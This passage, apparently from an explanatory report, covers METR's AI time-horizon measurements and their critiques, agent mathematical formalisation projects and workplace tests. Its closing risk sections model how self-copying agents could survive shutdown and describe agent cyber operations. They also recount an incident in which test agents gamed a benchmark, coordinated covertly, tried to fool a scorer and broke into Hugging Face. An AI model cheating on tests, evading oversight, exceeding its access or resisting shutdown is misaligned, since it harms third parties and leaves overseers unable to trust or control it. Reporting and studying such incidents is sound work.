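Here α is higher for more able agents, and β is the steepness of the decline. Each doubling of the time a human needs divides the odds of success by the same factor. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

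Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6. The curve then gives these chances:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 12 minutes, so someone who needed the agent to succeed four times out of five could trust it only with tasks much shorter than the headline figure.

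Ord's half-life is a theory of why agents fail at long tasks, while METR uses its curve only because the shape is convenient. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of maths puzzles. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that one benchmark, dependent on which people were timed and which tasks were chosen.

Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explained that an agent that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. Success on the long tasks flattens the whole curve, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length. If β fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in the example and the 50% horizon stayed at an hour, the 80% horizon would fall from 12 minutes to about five, even if the agent had become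 no worse at any short task.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code more quickly and look fewer things up. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, spent weeks searching one building in *Pokémon Red*.

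The people in METR's tests were also new to the projects. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not amount to a day of that employee's work.

The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and also when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes newer tasks that require judgement, on which results are much weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with company data on real work, where results are also much weaker.

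A time horizon also cannot show which cause of failure matters most. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. That is consistent with compounding errors, but lost facts and poor plans would also make success fall as tasks get longer.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

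In early 2026, METR replaced its first set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and retested 14 models. The last row of this table comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the other rows are METR's estimates with the new set.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
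| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Less than three years after GPT-4, Opus 4.6 had a horizon about 200 times as long. Very little of that growth came in the first year. GPT-4o could finish tasks barely longer than GPT-4 could, and most of the increase came with the reasoning models of 2025 and their successors.

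These figures depend considerably on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, and more than an hour longer on the new set. But the horizon fell by 35% for the oldest version of GPT-4, and by 57% for a version from November 2023. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but found that this had a relatively small effect. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

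A mistake in fitting the curve also inflated the models' horizons. When METR (2026) corrected it in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. The estimate of five hours and 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates this correction, so its true horizon on these tasks may be nearer four and a half hours.

The ranges get wider towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of tasks that the agents it tested failed. To find the point where success drops to 50%, researchers need plenty of tasks on both sides of it. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that were estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. That left very few hard tasks to show where its limit was, so different results on two or three of them could have moved the estimate by many hours.

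METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take them eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Finding professionals who will spend several days on a test, and who then succeed, is slow and expensive. Adding long tasks still reduced the uncertainty. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the old set of tasks and 2.3 times with the new one.

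In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it last updated that version of the page. The tasks could show that these models were better than GPT-5, but could no longer measure by how much.

### The November 2026 update

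METR published a new analysis on 20 November 2026 that included tasks it expects to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% range of 2.1 to 4.9 months. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 200 hours, or five working weeks, in July 2027.

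The extrapolation also gives a rough idea of the present level. July is about eight months after the November update, enough for a little over two doublings, so the trend line must have been at around 43 hours then. This agrees with a report from The Information, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

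The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. From a starting point of 43 hours, a doubling time of 4.9 months would give about 130 hours in July 2027, and one of 2.1 months would give about 600. Uncertainty about the starting point widens the range further.

Growth since 2023 has probably been faster than the long-run average, but the data are not enough to tell whether it sped up further in 2026. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. With the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the doubling time was 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024. The new range of 2.1 to 4.9 months includes both later figures but not the original seven months.

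Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to predict even a year ahead. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed more than 100 hours. The November trend is just above the top of her original range and well below her revised guess, though the comparison is loose because METR has changed the tasks.

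### Are the human times right?

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, though it usually comes from only a few successful attempts and sometimes from an estimate. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. The ranges around the models' horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

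The horizons themselves were less certain than the trend. People differ a lot in how quickly they do the same task. If METR's times were consistently too high or too low by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, and Opus 4.6's 12 hours would become either five hours or 28. The trend would hardly change, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time.

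One likely error makes agents look worse than they are. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, but people who failed a task would presumably have needed longer to finish it, so the recorded times are too short. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the agents' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

This may partly offset another problem. METR acknowledges that its contractors probably took longer than an expert doing similar work in a normal job, because they knew so little about each project. Which human time to use depends on whether you want to compare the agent with a stranger to the project or with the colleague who would otherwise do the work.

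An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but lacked the data to test this. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. People's estimates for the longest tasks, such as week-long projects, could also be too high, in which case recent growth is slower than it looks.

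### Is the curve right?

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 older tasks and the results of 26 AI models. They let the increase in difficulty vary from one doubling to the next where the data required it.

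They found that difficulty for the AI models rose fairly steadily with task length, except that the half-hour tasks in METR's set were not much harder than the two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that they had not just fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves to four-fifths of METR's 79 families of similar tasks and predicted the results on the rest. Their two new methods did better than METR's kind of curve on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because of six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons for those models were outside METR's original 95% ranges. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were almost the same.

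Most of the affected models are from the GPT-4 era, so the chart is least reliable for the models behind the early autonomous agents. GPT-4 could clearly do only very short tasks. But a later model that reached 15 minutes might have been only slightly more able, even though the chart would show two doublings. The chart is much more reliable for the increase from half an hour to many hours since early 2025.

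Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the pair's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth.

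Repeated runs also add less information than their number suggests. In 83% of cases, an AI model either passed all its runs on a task or failed all of them. If each run were an independent draw from the kind of curve METR uses, that figure would be only about 60%. Running an agent six more times on the same tasks would therefore do little to narrow the ranges. METR needs more tasks, especially long ones.

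Critics have proposed other curves, though the choice of curve affects forecasts more than the record so far. A comment on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that many curves besides the logistic one fit the results and still give exponential growth. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models of progress, which described the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

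The figure of 200 hours is therefore right only if agents keep improving at the same rate and the relationship between human time and difficulty stays much the same for tasks of several weeks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume the second condition holds. The old tasks took up to about 30 hours. Beyond that, the relationship could have another flat stretch, which agents would cross quickly, or a steep one that would hold them up for years.

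METR found similar exponential trends in several other kinds of work, with very different horizons, but this evidence doesn't settle the matter. A critic writing at Transformer, an AI news site, objected that the other tests share many of the same faults, including guessed human completion times, and that AI companies train their models for all of them. Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty in some areas. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that another group found little connection across a wide range of office tasks.

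### When a long project is many short tasks

By early 2026, agents had finished some projects much longer than METR's horizons. Cotra's examples include a web browser and a C compiler, which translates code in the language C into instructions for a computer. One person would have needed weeks or months for either. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected.

All of these projects had very precise specifications, and Cotra thought agents might already have a horizon of more than 100 hours on work like that. She also offered a more general explanation, that longer tasks tend to be easier to divide. Several people would find it nearly impossible to share a one-hour debugging job, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job is easier to split, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually benefits from a written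 design and a list of separate jobs, and work that takes years almost always has to be divided among people.

If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an agent doesn't need a one-year horizon to do a year's work. Cotra suggests that once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project of almost any size by dividing it up for others to do. She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that a list of tasks doesn't give them. Dividing a six-month project into tasks that don't require that understanding might itself take two months.

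The largest tests of this idea so far are two mathematics projects from autumn 2026, in which teams of agents rewrote known proofs in a form a computer could check.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor on one part. The proof relies on a lot of earlier mathematics, and a computer can check it only if somebody writes all of that out in full detail.

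Dozens of Anthropic's agents did this in Lean in 11 days, with one researcher directing them. Mathematicians had already supplied the proof, which was the most difficult part. The agents had to fill in every step that mathematicians leave out as obvious to other mathematicians.

Lean was just as important, because it either accepts an agent's proof of a small statement or reports where the proof fails. Other agents can then use an accepted statement without checking it again. Lean catches a false step before it can affect later work, so errors do not compound in the usual way, as they did when an agent misread a delivery date in Vending-Bench. If an agent fails to prove a statement nine times and succeeds on the tenth, it loses only the time and money it spent.

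Lean cannot check whether a statement means what people think it means. If an agent defined "whole number" wrongly, it could prove a different theorem and still pass every check. Somebody has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof runs to 13 million lines, that is easy because the statement fits on one line and uses only basic arithmetic.

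The agents' early trouble keeping track of the whole project supports Cotra's doubt about dividing up work. The repeat in November, with a lead agent in charge, does not remove that doubt, because it started with a list of intermediate statements, so the work was already partly divided.

### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced an even larger project in October 2026, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Many mathematicians worked over several decades on the human proof that the list is complete, which runs to about 15,000 pages.

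Dozens of agents directed by Axiom Math's staff produced a computer-checked version of a published proof in 24 days. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians had already found the argument, so the agents had a detailed plan to follow. The proof also came in parts, so many agents could work at once.

But the agents could not simply copy the plan, because their work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A proof checker rejects any faulty step, so the finished version must include a correct argument wherever the original had a mistake. The agents' version is also more certain than the original papers, since very few people could have read all 15,000 pages carefully enough to find every mistake.

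The final statement takes more work to check than Fermat's because it includes a long list of groups, some with complicated definitions. Experts have to confirm that each definition describes the intended group, since an incorrect one would mean that the proof is of a different statement.

These projects do not show that agents have a time horizon of many years. METR does not count work as one long task if people could easily divide it among themselves, and different agents could prove much of each proof's content separately. The 11 and 24 days are also how long a whole team of agents took, not how long one person would need. Cotra mentions a proposal from a METR colleague, Tom, to measure very large projects by how long a big team of people would need. That would remove most of the length that comes from the amount of work and leave the parts that have to happen in order. Nobody has timed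 a human team on either proof, so there is no human figure to compare with the agents' times.

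## Where do agents still stall?

Agents finished the two large proofs with a published argument to follow and a computer that rejected every false step, but few jobs come with either. When OpenAI's researchers give agents a task that would take a person two to four hours, the agents still fail about half the time unless somebody helps. They get stuck in endless loops less often than the agents of 2023 did, and more often deliver work that looks finished but that a competent colleague would send back. Most of these failures occur in work that lacks quick feedback on whether the result is good, though that does not explain all of them.

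### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers delegate so much work to coding agents that the company can measure the agents' success on real jobs instead of tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

That average covers very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Checking a training run mostly means watching measurements and noticing when one looks wrong. Inference code has to be correct, run fast, and fit into a large existing system.

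Agents also do well at repairs. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that colleagues think agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. By contrast, very little of the text that agents generated was high-level planning. That could mean agents are bad at it, or only that researchers prefer to do it themselves.

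The September report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That direction matters a great deal, because over the preceding six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. The rate of unaided success at that length was therefore less than half the overall success rate.

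### Why the trend is hard to read

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not mean that agents became twice as good at the same work.

Suppose agents succeed at 79% of run checks and 25% of inference coding, and never improve at either. If a tenth of the delegated tasks are checks and the rest are inference coding, the overall success rate is 30%. If researchers notice what agents are good at and raise the share of checks to four tenths, the rate rises to 47%, which would look like rapid progress on a chart.

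Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. Suppose agents then improve to 90% on checks and 40% on coding, and researchers respond by handing over much more coding, until checks are back to a tenth of the total. The overall success rate drops to 45%, even though agents have improved at both jobs.

Both kinds of change seem to have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, researchers made much more use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help, which agents do well. They also delegated more high-level work and longer tasks. Looking only at tasks of two to four hours removes the effect of length, but those tasks may still have become easier or harder. Researchers also delegate more overall. The median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's public prices. Udinmwen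 reports that some researchers now use up to $23,000 worth a day. People who delegate that much are probably handing over jobs they would once have done themselves.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify each session's outcome, grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. If 30 of 100 sessions were unclear and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the unclear sessions failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded.

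So the exact size of the improvement is doubtful. But the troubleshooting teams lost much of their audience. That evidence does not depend on any classifier, and it is hard to explain unless agents became more useful.

### Epoch AI's work test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests agents on its own employees' regular jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks.

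In an October round of the test, with slightly older models, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded the agents' work with the rubrics they would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

The 65% figure overstates how close the work was to being usable, because the agents may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. Finding the faulty third can also take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

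In one failure, GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could generate, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A researcher who saw that many blanks would probably have suspected the setup, raised the limit and started again. GPT-6 Astra instead treated the blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had not lost the goal or repeated itself, and a reader who did not check the settings might well have believed the result.

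Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style, but it produced a chart cluttered with too much information. A human designer given the same task made a simple one. Agents generally did better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at jobs that required them to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment.

Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful, but the average can then stay low while agents take over more of the work. In an earlier version of the exercise, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task.

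All of this comes from one small research organisation that wrote its own standards. A less demanding employer might have accepted some of the work.

### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included tasks beyond coding that rely on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

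Models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. Accounts differ on whether METR's researchers found any of the AI-designed tests useful. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that they found none useful. Even if that is correct, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often METR's staff would approve a colleague's proposal. Good ideas for new tests are rare, and if experts approved only one human proposal in ten, an equally good AI model could easily fail several times in a row.

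The argument task is more informative because it has a human comparison. But philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good, so a model's low score may partly reflect disagreement with whoever set the standard. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, welcomed METR's move towards open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short, but thought much more work was needed to understand why.

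In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested AI models' research judgment against the published work of a leading political scientist. On this test, called SnyderBench, the newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Study design has recognised standards. A reviewer can point to a missing comparison group or a confusion of cause and effect, and textbooks explain how to fix both. There is no similar list of faults for research questions, and a question's value may not be clear until other people have spent years building on the answer. The models may also have had an advantage in design if they had learned from the published studies and later criticism of them.

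### Are real horizons 33 times shorter?

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that results like OpenAI's discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier, so a time horizon measured on a benchmark is weak evidence of what agents can do in a company.

Naam compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with two kinds of prediction. One is an estimate of METR's time horizon based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other is *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast from 2025 in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. All his figures are for the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and they show how many times longer the predicted horizon is than the one inside each company:

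| Prediction | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon estimated for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| METR horizon estimated for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

Dividing the 26.7 hours predicted in the last row by the ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. By these figures, agents reached 80% reliability only on jobs that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The two companies' results are close, which makes it less likely that one of them measured badly.

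The predicted horizons are much less certain. METR did not observe them. They come from applying the relationship between index scores and time horizons in earlier models to newer ones, assuming the pattern still holds. The prediction of 26.7 hours is also beyond what METR's older tasks could reliably measure. If METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten, as Moss argued, correcting them could remove most of Naam's gap or make it far larger.

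Choosing 80% success also makes the result very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with a task's length. Some delegated tasks are impossible, and some requests are too vague for anyone to carry out. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours on tasks that can be done, and its success declines with length as in METR's curve, with a β of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is then about two hours. Now suppose that 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible:

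- To succeed 80% of the time overall, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks (0.80/0.85).
- It can do that only on tasks of about 24 minutes, so its 80% horizon has fallen by a factor of five.
- Its 50% horizon has fallen by only a third, to about six and a half hours.

If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but nobody does that for a researcher's requests. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received, along with doubts about Epoch's index and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies he studied. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has published much less detail than OpenAI.

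The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours. METR's trend line was then at about 34 hours, so the benchmark horizon was around 14 times as long, versus 133 times in Naam's comparison for the best models at 80%. This comparison is rough too, but it shows how much the gap depends on the chosen success rate. OpenAI's agents also seem to fail surprisingly often on short tasks. If they had the same chance of failing for each minute a task takes a human, their 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes, not 12.

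The human times also differ, because METR's come from newcomers to a project. If a company estimates times for its own staff, who know the code well enough to work three times as fast, the same job will count as a third as long. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for AI rises little with task length among METR's short tasks. If the same is true of OpenAI's, a small change in agents' reliability could move the 80% horizon from 12 minutes up to 30 or down to five. Ratios of human times are a poor measure of how far behind agents are in that range.

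Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. Success rates on longer tasks fit that argument less well. They rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which on a METR-style curve with a β of 0.6 is equivalent to the horizon doubling about every four months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's own trend. Changing delegation habits make this estimate uncertain. Both results could be right if a steady share of tasks fails for reasons unrelated to length, because those failures would hold down the 80% horizon while agents get better at longer tasks.

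Past forecasts are some evidence against Naam's view that people expect too much of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that most were too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, and only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic. But Todd wrote a month before Naam and did not address his argument about real work. Benchmark scores may have risen faster than forecasters expected and still exaggerate what agents can do in a company.

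Naam is right that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that agents can reliably do a week of an employee's work. But his figure of 33 to 41 does not establish the size of the gap, which could be a few times or a few dozen times, depending on the success rate, how long the tasks take humans and how many requests are impossible.

### Feedback, context or judgment?

The three common explanations for these failures are that agents get no feedback on their work, that they lack information a colleague would have, and that they have poor judgment.

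Missing feedback best explains the overall pattern. Agents do well at proofs, where a verifier checks every step, and at monitoring training runs, where new measurements keep arriving. They do badly at designing tests and planning research, where a mistake may not become obvious for months. But some failures don't fit this explanation. Engineers can run inference code and time it, yet agents still failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra misread a clear warning in the results of its pilot experiment. People also did better than the models at judging philosophical arguments, though they too get no feedback while they read.

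Feedback during training may matter more. Developers can easily score code or a mathematical answer. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary. People learn to make such choices through years of feedback from teachers, editors and colleagues. A model that never received a useful score for its choice of questions has had little chance to learn from its bad choices.

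Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) gives some direct support for this. Hall and Myers cite it as finding that AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and is now better than that of human experts. The analysis used eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent carried them out. The model's choices soon led to measurable results, but making them still took judgment, so agents that simply lacked judgment should have done badly.

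Other failures come from a lack of context. When an agent succeeds after a researcher steps in, it could evidently do most of the work but needed a fact, a correction or a decision. Employees know which old results nobody trusts and what the team tried last year, but often none of this is written down. Troubleshooting OpenAI's infrastructure also takes a lot of local knowledge, but agents do well at it, since much of that knowledge is in code and logs they can read. Better records may also have helped the shop in Project Vend reduce its losses.

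In both the Epoch test and the argument task, the agent had the relevant material and used it poorly. In the Epoch test, Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style and still got the chart wrong, so more context would not have been enough. A lack of context doesn't explain the argument task very well either, since most of what a reader needs is in the argument itself.

"Poor judgment" is a reasonable description of that failure, but not much of an explanation. Agents' judgment is very uneven. They now choose experiments better than experts and design better studies than a leading political scientist, but they choose worse questions and misread a flaw in their own setup. Training is a plausible reason for the difference, because it mainly rewards models on work that somebody can score. The evidence is still indirect, since none of these studies trained a model on graded examples of judgment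 and tested whether it improved on new kinds of judgment.

People might still have to do some of the work even if agents score much better. When the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan tested agents on open-ended research, he found limits in their creativity and judgment, but he doesn't base his prediction on those limits because they might soon disappear. He expects agents to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the work between the tasks, which is necessary but hard to describe. In OpenAI's case, that would include deciding what to delegate, noticing that a request was a mistake, and combining the results.

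## What does longer autonomous work mean for risk?

The early agents were harmless partly because they could not finish long tasks. ChaosGPT was given the goal of destroying humanity, but it produced only two tweets. An agent that gets stuck on a recipe website would probably get stuck on a bank's website too, so the faults that annoyed users in 2023 also protected other people. Much of that protection is gone when the task is breaking into computer systems, where an agent quickly learns whether an attempt has worked. More of it remains when an agent has to keep running while people try to shut it down, or carry out a research programme without direction.

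### Copying and survival

The agents in the 2023 ARC Evals study were far from able to support and copy themselves. The main limit was poor recovery from errors, made worse by clumsy tools. Error recovery and tools have both improved a great deal since. Earning money is still hard for agents, as the losses of Andon Labs' agent-run businesses suggest. An agent could steal instead, but theft would give people a reason to look for the agent.

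An agent that tries to keep running indefinitely never finishes its task, so small daily risks of being shut down add up. If people have a 1% chance each day of finding and stopping a running agent, it has an even chance of lasting 69 days. Copying can offset this risk. Suppose each copy makes another at a steady rate *r*, and people shut down each copy at a rate *q*, independently of the others. If *q* is at least as large as *r*, all the copies eventually disappear. If *r* is larger, the chance that one copy and all its descendants are eventually shut down is *q*/*r*. When a copy makes another every 20 days on average and lasts 40 days on average, that chance is one half. With ten copies at the start, it is about one in a thousand.

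The assumption that shutdowns are independent is doubtful. Copies of the same model may share accounts, a hosting company and habits, so whoever finds one may soon find the rest. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises METR's assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their company's permission, but could not make these very robust against active efforts to shut them down. That judgement applies to early 2026, and the models have improved since then.

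### Long cyber operations

Breaking into a network takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, so early agents should have been bad at it. But an attacker gets fast feedback, since a password either works or doesn't. That makes the work closer to debugging than to running a shop, and agents have improved at it quickly.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of them in the best of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed almost the same number of steps on average. An agent that never repaired an error would have to get about 97.9% of steps right to complete all 32 half the time. The results varied with the number of tokens each model could use, so an attacker can partly make up for a weaker agent by paying for a longer run.

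Some people think the danger is exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, although Anthropic had presented Mythos as a massive advance. This is a good argument that Mythos isn't unique, but not that the abilities are harmless, because it means that two companies' models had them. By September, OpenAI had rated its own GPT-6 Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

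### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and submit a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days, and intended to keep them apart. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness, which left many agents with an impossible task.

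Some of these agents started looking for ways to cheat and noticed traces of one another in a system they all used to install software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent turned that system into a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

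The agents took four hours to work out how to generate the right flag for any task, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the automatic scorer would check their transcripts, the records of their runs, to see how they had got the flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, and some began looking for Hugging Face login details, hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

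An agent found working login details on 10 July and a way into the company's servers the next morning. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join in, and about 700 took part in total. They reached private files and databases. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

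OpenAI was not running the check that the agents were trying to fool. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already generated. As in Vending-Bench, a mistaken belief led to a long series of bad actions, but these agents were capable enough to do real damage. An agent could not test the belief and then keep working, because the scorer ran only after the agent had finished.

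### Persistence and cooperation

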